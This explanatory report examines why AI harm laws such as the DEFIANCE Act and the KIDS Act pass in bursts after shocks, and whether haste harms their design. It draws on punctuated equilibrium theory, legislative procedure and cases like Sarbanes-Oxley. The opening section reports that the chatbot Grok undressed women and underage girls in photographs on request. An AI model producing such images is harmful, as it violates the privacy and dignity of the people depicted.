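# Sudden AI harm laws: why they pass in bursts, and whether haste leaves them badly designed

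## What makes a law sudden, and what makes it well specified

Sudden AI harm laws are statutes and official rulings that governments adopt soon after a shocking event involving AI, often with almost no opposition. The American ones mostly cover cloned voices in automated phone calls, fake sexual images of real people, and chatbots that talk with children.

One bill of this kind passed the US Senate on 13 January 2026. Users of the social network X had discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women and underage girls in photographs on request. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, described this on the Senate floor and asked his colleagues to take the DEFIANCE Act out of committee and pass it immediately. The bill would let people sue those who make or spread realistic sexual fakes of them. No senator objected, so it passed without a roll call (Congressional Record, 2026). The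 Senate was responding to a "widening uproar" over the images, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

Many people distrust laws made this way. The UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009) summarises a House of Lords committee's argument that governments should rush bills only in exceptional circumstances. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that members with less time to deliberate and propose changes are more likely to let through legal errors and unintended consequences. That is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't settle whether high attention after a shock reliably produces a badly designed law. Slow laws go wrong too, so a fair answer has to judge fast and slow laws by the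 same test.

Salience is how much public and political attention an issue has at a given time. It can be high without any law following. In September 2026, several current and former employees of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their own products, and members of both parties proposed new bills or revived old ones. The Speaker still signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

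A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely reported event that draws the public and lawmakers to a problem at the same moment, as the Grok images did. Political scientists have found that policy mostly stays still or shifts slightly but occasionally changes a great deal, which they call punctuated equilibrium. Focusing events are one possible source of the big changes. An event's size is a poor guide to whether it will matter. Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI executive quoted by Bracy (2026) in *AI risks are here*, put more weight on timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine.

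A law's mechanism is the set of rules for who must do what, when, on whose complaint, and under what penalty. Two bills can share a title, a purpose and the support of the same grieving family but have quite different mechanisms. Most of what follows is about mechanisms.

### Two clocks

People call a law sudden either because it passed soon after the event that triggered it or because it passed soon after the first similar bill was introduced. The event clock measures the first interval in days, and the bill clock measures the second in years.

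The event clock and the bill clock give very different results for the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate acted while the reports about Grok were still fresh, and Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described the bill as "fast-tracked". But the Senate had already passed the measure unanimously in the previous Congress, and the text amends a 2022 statute that had given people a right to sue over real intimate images. Whatever faults the bill has, its sponsors did not write it in a rush to respond to Grok.

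Despite the quick vote, the bill did not quickly become law. CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) that the bill was still stalled in the House in November 2026, when Hilton returned to lobby for a vote. By then the event clock had run for ten months. The campaign group Fight for the Future warned in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters would have to start again in a new Congress if the House adjourned in December without voting.

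A legislature can also act quickly from start to finish. After the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland in 1998, the British Parliament passed a terrorism act within two days of its recall from recess, according to the Institute for Government.

The distinction matters because the usual worry about haste is a worry about the bill clock. A fast vote after a shock greatly reduces deliberation if lawmakers began drafting only after the shock, but has little effect if they had already spent years on the text.

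Both clocks require a judgment about where to start. Durbin's speech also mentioned a school in McHenry County, Illinois, where at least 22 students learned in March 2024 that they appeared in deepfakes. If the event clock starts there, the Senate took 22 months. It usually makes most sense to start from the latest event that the sponsors cite, since that event got the bill onto the floor. Deciding which earlier bills count as "similar" also takes care, because a bill on the same topic with a different mechanism gives drafters much less to learn from than an earlier version of the same text.

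### Shortcuts through Congress, and what they skip

Ordinarily, a committee studies a bill, may hold hearings with witnesses, amends the text in a session called a markup, and sends it to the floor with a written report. Members then debate it, sometimes amend it again, and vote. Three shortcuts skip parts of this process.

The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Party leaders first send every Senate office a recorded message over a dedicated telephone line, the "hotline", asking whether anyone opposes passing the bill without debate. If nobody does, the Senate calls up the bill and passes it in minutes or less, as Heitshusen and Rybicki (2010) explained in *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote*. The same method can take a bill away from a committee that has not finished with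 it, or pass it on the day a senator introduces it. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* gives the example of a bill on a veterans' hospital in Denver. Because a bill can pass this way without a hearing, markup, debate or record of each senator's position, unanimous passage does not show that every senator supported it.

Suspension of the rules is the nearest House equivalent. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and passage requires two thirds of those voting. The committee need not have met on the bill or written a report, and members cannot raise the objections that House rules would otherwise allow. The Speaker decides which bills get this treatment, and no member has a right to demand it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2022). The DEFIANCE Act is waiting for the Speaker's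 decision.

In June 2026, the House used this procedure to pass the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes parental controls for AI chatbots. The vote was 267 to 117, eleven more than the two-thirds it needed. A committee had approved a version in March on a party-line vote. Roll Call reported that the committee's leaders unveiled a compromise the week before the floor vote and published a further revision on the Friday, three days before it. The Friday text dropped a requirement for verifiable parental consent and a clause protecting encryption. Those are substantial design choices, and members on the floor could only accept or reject the whole package.

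The third shortcut is to attach the law to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as a bill that funds the government. Senators may offer amendments unrelated to the bill under debate, and the Senate may vote on them even if the relevant committee never studied them, according to a Congressional Research Service guide to the Senate floor. A member who dislikes the addition must accept it or vote against the whole bill. In a 2025 speech in the Congressional Record, Senator Martin Heinrich complained that Republicans had "airdropped" into a funding bill, at the last minute, a provision that let eight of their own senators collect millions of dollars. Ordinary policy also passes this way. The 2022 right to sue over intimate images, which the DEFIANCE Act would extend to fakes, is section 1309 of that year's giant spending act.

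A bill that moves quickly may also lack a full cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and its estimates also cover duties that a bill places on states and private companies, according to CBO's *Cost Estimates*. That requirement does not cover a bill discharged from committee by unanimous consent, because the committee has not approved it. For bills on the suspension list, CBO estimates effects on direct spending and revenues, according to its *Cost Estimates Search*. Those figures are useful to a budget committee but little help in working out what a removal deadline would cost a small website.

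None of these shortcuts is a sign of panic by itself, because Congress uses them routinely. Across the ten Congresses from 1989 to 2008, Heitshusen and Rybicki found that the Senate approved an average of 93% of measures without a roll call. (Their count includes resolutions with no legal force, so the share for laws may differ.) In 2023 and 2024 the House took up 681 of its 1,032 floor measures under suspension, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each. Committees had formally approved 74% of those bills, though only half came with a written report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). The limits on amendment and debate in the ordinary House process are also among the tightest in over a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills*.

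Procedure is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because it shows only which steps Congress could have skipped. Learning which steps it did skip requires looking at the history of the particular bill, including private negotiations that leave little trace.

### Six design questions

The six questions below are a fixed set for judging whether a law is well specified. They concern the law's mechanism, not whether its goal is good. The examples are simplified.

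1. Coverage: who and what does the law reach? A good answer is "any realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, whatever software produced it". A bad one is "harmful AI content", with neither "harmful" nor "AI" defined.
2. Trigger: what knowledge or notice starts the duty? A good answer is a complaint from the person shown that identifies the image. A bad one is a duty that begins when a company "should be aware" of a problem somewhere on its service.
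3. Duty: what must somebody do, and by when? "Take the image down within 48 hours" is good. "Respond appropriately" is bad.
4. Exceptions: what conduct does the law excuse? A good answer protects a victim who hands the image to the police as evidence. A bad one excuses any fake that carries a label, since the label does not undo the harm to the person shown.
5. Enforcement: who acts on a breach, with what money and what penalty? A good answer is an agency with staff for the job and a stated fine. A bad one is a large fine that no agency has the budget to pursue.
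6. Correction: how will anyone find and fix mistakes? A good answer is a scheduled review, or a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A bad one is silence, so that an error stays until a court or the next scandal exposes it.

The DEFIANCE Act does fairly well on this list, though it passed the Senate with almost no debate. Its definition of an "intimate digital forgery" applies to any technology and requires that a reasonable person could not tell the image from a real one. It expressly covers such images even if they are labeled as fake. The person sued must have known that there was no consent, or recklessly disregarded the lack of it. Damages are $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims have ten years to sue, according to the summary in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).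 State laws that protect victims at least as well would stay in force, so states could fill gaps. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, praises the bill's specificity as a safeguard against censorship.

The bill's weak spots are in enforcement and coverage. According to its own findings, victims may be unable to learn who created an image, and a right to sue is little use if they can't identify the defendant. Durbin told the Senate that X could face suits for reckless misconduct, while Bloomberg Government described a right to sue the perpetrators who create the images. Whether the bill covers the Grok affair, which got it moving, may depend on whether a company "makes" a picture that its chatbot produces at a user's request.

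### Vague is not the same as badly specified

These six questions were assembled for this reference, and no legislature uses this exact list. The Lords committee drew up a similar list for British governments to answer whenever they fast-track a bill. Baroness Laing, a committee member, counted 14 questions on it and complained in Hansard that ministers had left some unanswered. Those questions are largely about the reasons for hurrying, whereas the six here are about the resulting law.

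The list favours precision, which is not always a virtue. The KIDS Act would make platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children. A rival Senate bill would impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Neither specifies exactly what a platform must build. That can be deliberate, because a list of required features becomes outdated when products change, whereas courts can apply a general standard to products nobody had imagined. But a general standard also creates uncertainty and gives power to whoever interprets it. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Roll Call that the House bill would give officials "unprecedented power" over the design of the internet.

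A vague rule leaves a question for someone else to settle, usually a court or an agency. A rule is badly specified if nobody is assigned to settle the question, or if the rule settles it in a way that defeats the law's purpose. The KIDS Act's protections for users whom a platform "knows" to be minors are a borderline case. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital-rights group, argued that services would protect themselves by collecting identity documents or face scans from everyone. If he is right, the word "knows" would in practice require age checks that the bill does not openly impose.

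Precise rules can fail too. A ban on sexual images made with "generative AI" would be easy to apply, but it would miss the same picture made by hand in a photo editor. A 48-hour deadline is exact, but it does little if an image spreads through a school in an afternoon. A law could do well on all six questions and still change nothing, because the questions cover only its text and the arrangements around it, and the harm also depends on many other things.

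This report applies the test to a federal ruling on AI voices in robocalls, the Take It Down Act's removal duty for intimate images, state deepfake bans, laws on chatbots and children, and several laws that took years to pass.

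## Why attention and lawmaking come in bursts

Governments always hear about more problems than they can deal with. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) bases its account of policymaking on this scarcity of attention, which forces leaders to rank problems and leave most of them waiting. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, both American political scientists, brought the idea of punctuated equilibrium to the study of policy. Their work drew on older research into how the public gains and loses interest.

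### How alarm fades

In his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology", the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem moves through five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists but few people apart from experts notice it. In the second stage, which Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, many people learn of the problem at once and believe that the country can fix it. The public then realises how much real progress would cost, and in the fourth stage interest gradually declines. In the final, post-problem stage, the problem gets little notice, though it may be no smaller.

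If Downs is right, a law that depends on public alarm has to pass before people start to consider the costs. The DEFIANCE Act fits this pattern fairly well, since it passed the Senate at the height of the alarm over Grok and then stalled in the House.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the cycle against the history of US federal organisations. Activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. This is some evidence that government acts when the public is concerned, but it covers agencies, not statutes, and a legislature has more ways to avoid acting while concern is high.

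### Three streams and a window

Downs explained why attention rises and falls, but not why many alarms produce no law. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, took up that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams of activity.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should act on. Statistics, a disaster, or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists draft, debate and revise proposals, often for years. Proposals survive if they look workable and affordable and fit the values of the people who must approve them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

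A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time in a favourite proposal and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the proposal usually has to exist beforehand, because attention often moves on before anyone can develop one.

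Policy entrepreneurs can influence how a problem is understood because most problems are ambiguous. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say Kingdon's framework explains policymaking when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. The Grok images could count as a sex crime, a breach of privacy or a defective product, and each reading suits a different bill. Durbin and his allies already had a bill for one of these readings, so in the Senate Kingdon's three streams of problem, policy and politics met. The House had the same problem and the same text before it but lacked the political will.

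Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) uses Kingdon's work to ask why governments never adopt some of the proposals that reach their agendas. Kingdon's framework can look better than it is when applied only to laws that passed. Every enacted law had a problem, a proposal and enough votes, so an analyst can always find the three streams afterwards. The harder test is to predict which policy windows will close without a new law.

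### Monopolies, images and venues

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones explained both the quiet years and the sudden changes with one theory. They borrowed the term punctuated equilibrium from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had used it in 1972 to describe species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, by the political scientists Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, explains how the policy version works.

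In most policy fields, a small, stable group of legislators, officials and interest groups usually controls the agenda. This group, called a policy monopoly, shares a policy image, a common understanding of what the issue is about. Outsiders have little reason to interfere as long as they accept that image. The formal hurdles of lawmaking also protect the group, since anyone who wants a change has to get several institutions to agree. Outsiders' acceptance and the formal hurdles together produce negative feedback, in which the system counteracts disturbances as a thermostat counteracts changes in room temperature. The members of the monopoly adjust policy a little at a time.

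In positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. An event or trend gives people a new image of the issue. This draws in new participants, whose arguments and complaints spread the image further. Some of them take the issue to a venue that the old group does not control, such as a different committee, a court, a state legislature or the national leadership. Political scientists call this venue shopping when it is deliberate. American tobacco policy changed this way when the attorney general of Mississippi developed new legal theories against the industry and other states copied them. The companies eventually settled for hundreds of billions of dollars.

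Nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, they recalled that Americans in 1955 expected "atoms for peace" to supply electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later most people thought the technology dangerous and its promoters devious.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Germany kept its 1913 citizenship law, under which nationality passed by descent, through the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the Bonn Republic. Lawmakers made modest changes in 1977 and 1990. In May 1999 the Bundestag replaced the law with one that let children born and raised in Germany become citizens whatever their parents' descent. According to Beyer and colleagues, the debate had moved from the place of foreign workers in German society to the idea of a common civic identity. No disaster set off the change.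 A burst can happen without a shock because slow shifts in statistics or in the tone of news coverage can also change how people see an issue.

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars in this tradition remain vague about what makes national attention shift, and mostly rely on Kingdon's policy windows and outside shocks to explain it.

### Why some shocks matter more than others

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied shocks directly in his 1997 book *After Disaster* and found that different disasters lead to different kinds of politics. In later work, he and a co-author added that a focusing event should be fairly uncommon and confined to a particular place.

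In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over federal legislation on oil spill clean-ups. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

The Exxon Valdez case resembles the DEFIANCE Act in that lawmakers had been working on the problem long before the event that moved them to act. Comparing Exxon Valdez with Three Mile Island also suggests that AI harms are more likely to produce a quick law when the damage is visible. A faked nude picture of a real schoolgirl visibly harms an identifiable person, and hardly any politician will defend it. The danger that worried the AI companies' employees in September 2026 was closer to Three Mile Island, because most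 of the harm they feared had not yet happened. Two disasters do not establish a rule, and these two differ in more than visibility, but they do give a reason not to treat all shocks as equal.

### How friction stores up change

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) argue in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* that institutions fail to adjust smoothly because of friction, meaning the obstacles between a signal that something is wrong and a decision about it. People must notice the problem, gather information, bargain and clear formal hurdles such as votes in two chambers. These obstacles grow along the way. Getting a hearing on a bill is easier than getting a vote, and getting one chamber to pass it is easier than getting it enacted.

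American old-age pensions illustrate this. After Congress amended Social Security in 1939, two presidents urged further reform, commissions recommended it, and committees held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone. But for a decade Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then in August 1950 President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, until they slip.

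The simplest version of the model is R = βS − C, where R is the response, S is the strength of the signal, β is the benefit from acting on each unit of signal, and C is the cost of acting. Nothing happens until the total benefit, βS, exceeds the cost, so weak signals get no response.

Suppose, as a toy example, that pressure for a law on some AI harm rises by one unit a year. The legislature acts only when the accumulated pressure reaches five units, and then passes a law large enough to relieve all of it. In year 7, a scandal adds four extra units. The last column shows a legislature with no friction, which responds fully to each year's pressure.

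| Year | New pressure | Stored pressure | Size of law | Size with no friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 a year | rises from 1 to 4 | none | 1 a year |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 7 (scandal) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 a year | rises from 1 to 3 | none | 1 a year |

Without the scandal, the second law would have come in year 10. The scandal brings it forward by three years and releases in one year as much change as would have built up over six quiet years. The law is larger than the scandal, at size six against size four, because part of it responds to ordinary pressure that the legislature had not acted on. A journalist who compared only the two sizes might call the law an overreaction. The law's size also depends on when the scandal happens. The same scandal would have produced a law of size five in year 6 and one of size eight in year 9.

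The example assumes that unanswered pressure does not fade, whereas Downs thought that interest does. Suppose half of the stored pressure disappears each year before the new unit arrives. The total then creeps up towards two and never gets near the five needed for a law, so the legislature does nothing while things stay quiet. The scandal in year 7 still lifts the total to almost six, and a law passes. Here the law would not have passed without the scandal, whereas in the first version the scandal only changed the date of a law that was coming anyway. Real issues presumably lie somewhere between the two versions, but we can rarely tell where because nobody can measure stored pressure directly.

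### Tall centres and fat tails

Researchers can, however, measure the resulting changes in policy. If governments adjusted smoothly to events, and many independent causes fed into each adjustment, yearly changes would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should instead produce a taller centre and fatter tails, with most years bringing almost no change and very large changes happening more often than a bell curve allows. Moderate changes should be scarce.

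Kurtosis is the usual measure of this shape. It equals the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A change twice as far from the mean counts sixteen times as much, so extreme years dominate the result. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and higher values mean a more punctuated series.

Jones and colleagues calculated it for American data with over 300,000 observations in total. The budget series track the yearly change in spending on each category of government activity, adjusted for inflation. The other series include the number of statutes or hearings on each of 19 topics, and the change in each party's vote between elections.

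| Series | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Congressional budget authority, 1947–2000 | 85.29 |
| Federal budget outlays, 1800–1994 | 59.55 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Statutes | 23.81 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.18 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 |
| Dow Jones share index, daily changes | 7.63 |
| House elections | 3.67 |
| Normal curve | 3 |

Every series is more punctuated than a normal curve, and those with more friction in decision-making broadly rank higher. Budgets are at the top, while markets and elections, in which each person simply decides, are near the bottom. The match is imperfect, since hearings score higher than statutes even though a hearing is much easier to arrange than a law is to pass. Executive orders rank low, which makes some sense because a president can issue one alone.

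Kurtosis is so sensitive to extreme values that the authors dropped all changes above 1,000%. They call it flawed but the best direct comparison available, so they also checked which mathematical curves fit the data. All the series except the budgets fit a curve with moderately fat tails best, and the budgets fit one with still fatter tails.

Another objection is that shocks themselves may arrive in bursts, in which case even a frictionless government would act in bursts, as the stock market does. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) addressed this by comparing several institutions within each of three countries: the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Institutions in the same country face the same social and political issues, so differences between them should come from the institutions. In each country, friction increased at the later stages of the policy process, and every distribution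 had a kurtosis well above that of a normal curve. Since the three political systems are very different, this is good evidence that bursts aren't unique to the United States.

Party conflict also adds friction. *Measuring the Stasis*, a study of the federal budget and public laws, supports the argument that polarisation in Congress makes quiet periods longer and bursts of change rarer. If so, issues that divide the parties should wait longest, while those that don't can still move quickly once they get attention.

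### AI on the political agenda

Research on budgets and statutes covers decades, but research on AI's place on the agenda is newer and mostly examines what people wrote or said. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and gathered on its AI website. He read about 2,300 pages and coded each relevant paragraph for the problems, solutions and events it mentioned.

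He sorted events into two groups. "Traditional" events included technical advances, military rivalry and the adoption of AI by industry. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Nearly 96% of the events cited were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed the ethics of AI in some way, but the government hardly ever referred to particular harms, although newspapers had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars.

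This looks like the quiet phase that punctuated equilibrium theory describes, with experts in charge and AI seen as a source of growth and national strength. But executive agencies may simply be less inclined than legislators to cite scandals, as Schiff notes, and he did not study hearings or lobbying. He was also the only coder, so no second coder checked his judgments. His definition of a focusing event was looser than Birkland's, which matters for the 96% because Birkland would not count a technical advance unless it did sudden harm.

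A second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), examined whether public attention leads lawmakers' attention. It compared, week by week, 4.9 million posts about AI by members of the public on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and with *New York Times* coverage. In a week when public posting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary rise, Congress posted 22.4% more about AI. The influence of Congress on public posting was only about 2%.

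Members of Congress together averaged fewer than seven posts on AI a week, so the percentage increase amounts to only about one and a half posts. The link held for posts on AI and the economy, where the increase was 20.2%, but the 13.1% increase for posts about ethics was small enough relative to the noise that chance could explain it. To gauge the public, Schiff measured only people who use the hashtag "#AI", who probably care more about innovation than most people do.

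Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, because something he did not measure, such as a focusing event, may have influenced both groups. A widely reported event would produce the same pattern, with the public and Congress both posting more in the same week. The results fit the idea that public and congressional attention rise together, but they cannot show whether Congress was responding to public pressure or both were reacting to the same news.

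The number of opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched these newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three researchers divided the articles among themselves and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a present risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Articles on present risks increased most.

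Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14. No politician focused an article on long-term risk, and only three focused on a present risk. The sample is small, and opinion pages favour confident experts, so it may understate how much politicians were doing elsewhere. It does show that a product release set off a burst of attention without a disaster, and that this burst was largely outside party politics. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the Swedish parliament was fairly quiet on AI while the European Union was writing its AI Act, so national politics was not the main venue.

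The data in these three studies end in 2020, 2019 and 2023, before the best-known scandals over chatbots and sexual fakes, when officials seldom cited specific victims. By contrast, Durbin's speech in January 2026 gave a count of students at one Illinois school. The share of federal AI papers that cite scandals may well have risen since 2020, though one speech can't establish that.

### Timing and size, but not quality

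Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that laws will come in clusters after long gaps and that some will be very large, but it does not predict when. Geophysicists likewise know how often large earthquakes occur but cannot forecast a particular one.

The theory does not directly imply anything about whether a law is well designed. The statute data count the laws Congress passed on each topic, and the budget data record how much funding shifted. A law whose removal duty has a clear trigger would count the same as one whose removal duty has none.

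Jones and Baumgartner describe governments as processing information disproportionately, ignoring some signals and responding too strongly to others. Some scholars have gone on to develop theories of policy overreaction. But "disproportionate" refers to the size of a response relative to the signal, not to how well a law is designed, and Jones and colleagues concede that in most situations researchers cannot observe the signal precisely. Even a law clearly out of proportion to its trigger may have careful definitions and workable deadlines.

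The Social Security law of 1950 and Britain's terrorism act of 1998 both came in bursts. Lawmakers had spent years preparing only the first, and the theory does not capture that difference.

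## The view that haste makes bad law

In a 2006 speech, Tom Feeney, a Republican congressman from Florida, said Congress tends to have two speeds, "zero and overreact". He was attacking the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounting that Congress passed amid a run of corporate scandals. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published the speech in John and Feeney (2007), *Reforming Sarbanes-Oxley*.

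Punctuated equilibrium theory has room for both of Feeney's speeds, but it gives no reason to expect worse laws at the higher one. People who do expect worse laws have to explain how high salience damages a law's mechanism. Their best explanation has four parts:

1. Lack of information: a legislature that acts within weeks hears from few of the people the law will affect. Nobody checks how the definitions apply to unusual cases, so coverage and exceptions suffer.
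2. Narrow focus: public attention settles on one vivid feature of the problem, such as the app in the news. The law then misses the same harm done another way, or lawmakers misjudge how common the harm is.
3. Credit for acting: voters can see at once that a politician supported a law, but its results take years to appear and are hard to trace. Lawmakers therefore care more about passing something than about who will enforce it.
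4. Fear of opposing: a member who objects to a badly drafted clause risks looking like a friend of whoever caused the harm.

Fear of opposing the bill matters most, because it keeps members from fixing the problems the other three pressures cause. A member who spots a bad definition could often get it fixed in an afternoon by holding up the bill and explaining the problem. The argument doesn't depend on lawmakers being stupid or cynical, and hardly anyone denies that these pressures exist. People disagree about whether they are often strong enough to make laws passed after a shock worse than those the same legislature passes slowly.

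### How alarm feeds itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers a theory of why people focus narrowly and fear voicing opposition. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which people repeat a belief, which makes examples easier to recall and the belief seem more plausible.

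Two processes drive it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief they may doubt because they want approval or fear censure. Suppose two parents at a school meeting say that a chatbot app is dangerous. Three others, who know nothing about the app, agree. A sixth has read a study that found little harm but keeps quiet. A seventh arrives to find five people worried and nobody disagreeing, and reasonably concludes that the danger is well established.

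Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, and the town later built a neighbourhood on and around the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported residents' fears about their health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised protests that were shown on national television, and in August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency.

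In 1980 the governor's panel of experts did not endorse any of the reports of serious health effects, but this made little difference. Sceptics were accused of joining a cover-up. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. A 1982 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, using 6,000 samples, found no evidence of environmental contamination in the area.

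The crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996 led to a faster response. All 230 people on board died, and rumours of terrorism spread. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that the responsible officials did not believe the rumours but thought denying them would seem callous. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. The measures directly cost taxpayers about $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein argue that they may also have caused deaths, by making flying more expensive and so moving some travellers onto the roads, where the risk of death is higher.

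These histories suggest that fear of opposing has a real effect, but we can't tell from them how often it leads to bad policy, because the two scholars picked episodes that illustrate their theory. Some of the science is also in dispute. The scholars treat the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, as a false alarm, though they cite two scientists who wrote that the scare rested on solid evidence.

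The larger difficulty is that Kuran and Sunstein mostly criticise governments' priorities, not the design of laws. They think the money spent on waste dumps would have saved more lives if it had gone to reducing smoking or improving diets. Not every alarm depends on a cascade, either. Illinois students' faces did appear in sexual deepfakes, and people didn't have to rely on rumour to know it. The theory fits better where people can't check a claim themselves, such as how often long talks with a chatbot contribute to a suicide. Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledge that campaigns of this kind often do good by forcing attention onto long-ignored problems.

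### Too much policy

In 2012, the Israeli political scientist Moshe Maor formally defined policy overreaction as policy that imposes social costs without producing benefits to offset them, where both the costs and the benefits may be objective or perceived. Including perceptions makes the concept easier to study, since opinion polls can measure them. It also means that the same law can be an overreaction to one group and a sensible measure to another.

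In 2014 Baumgartner's co-author Bryan Jones, with Herschel Thomas and Michelle Wolfe, described a related idea, the policy bubble. In a policy bubble, a government keeps investing in one tool beyond its usefulness for the goal, much as buyers in a housing bubble pay more than the houses are worth. A central example is American crime control, where states kept building prisons and lengthening sentences for decades.

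The idea of policy bubbles supports the haste view less than one might expect. Imprisonment in the United States, for example, grew for more than thirty years through many separate decisions, and plenty of those were unhurried. But the idea does offer a reason why errors might last. If positive feedback continues after a law passes, the people who gain from the law will press for more of the same, and pressure to correct it may never build up.

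### Sarbanes-Oxley as a test

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the most detailed case against a single hurried law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She compared what Congress required of companies with research findings on those requirements.

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after executives falsified its accounts. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, after one day of debate. A stronger Senate bill was stuck in committee until the summer, when an accounting scandal broke at the telecoms company WorldCom and share prices were falling steeply. The Senate then debated it for a week under a procedure that restricted amendments. In late July the final version passed the Senate by 99 to 0 and the House by 423 to 3.

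Romano examined four provisions. An audit committee, which the first of them concerns, is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts.

| Provision | Studies Romano reviewed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee | 16 | 10 found no gain from complete independence, 5 found a gain, 1 was inconsistent |
| Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit | 25 | 15 found no link to audit quality, 1 found none at the largest firms, 3 found better audits, 5 found worse ones, 1 found worse ones in only one version of its model |
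| Companies may not lend to their executives | 1 | Most loans helped executives buy shares, and their shareholdings rose a little |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts | 2 | The two studies disagreed |

She concluded that the provisions were unlikely to help investors and that Congress had barely considered them. Of the 53 senators who spoke in the July debate, 23 discussed criminal penalties and 21 discussed the rule on auditors' other services, but only eight mentioned audit committees and six mentioned loans. No House member mentioned audit committees or loans.

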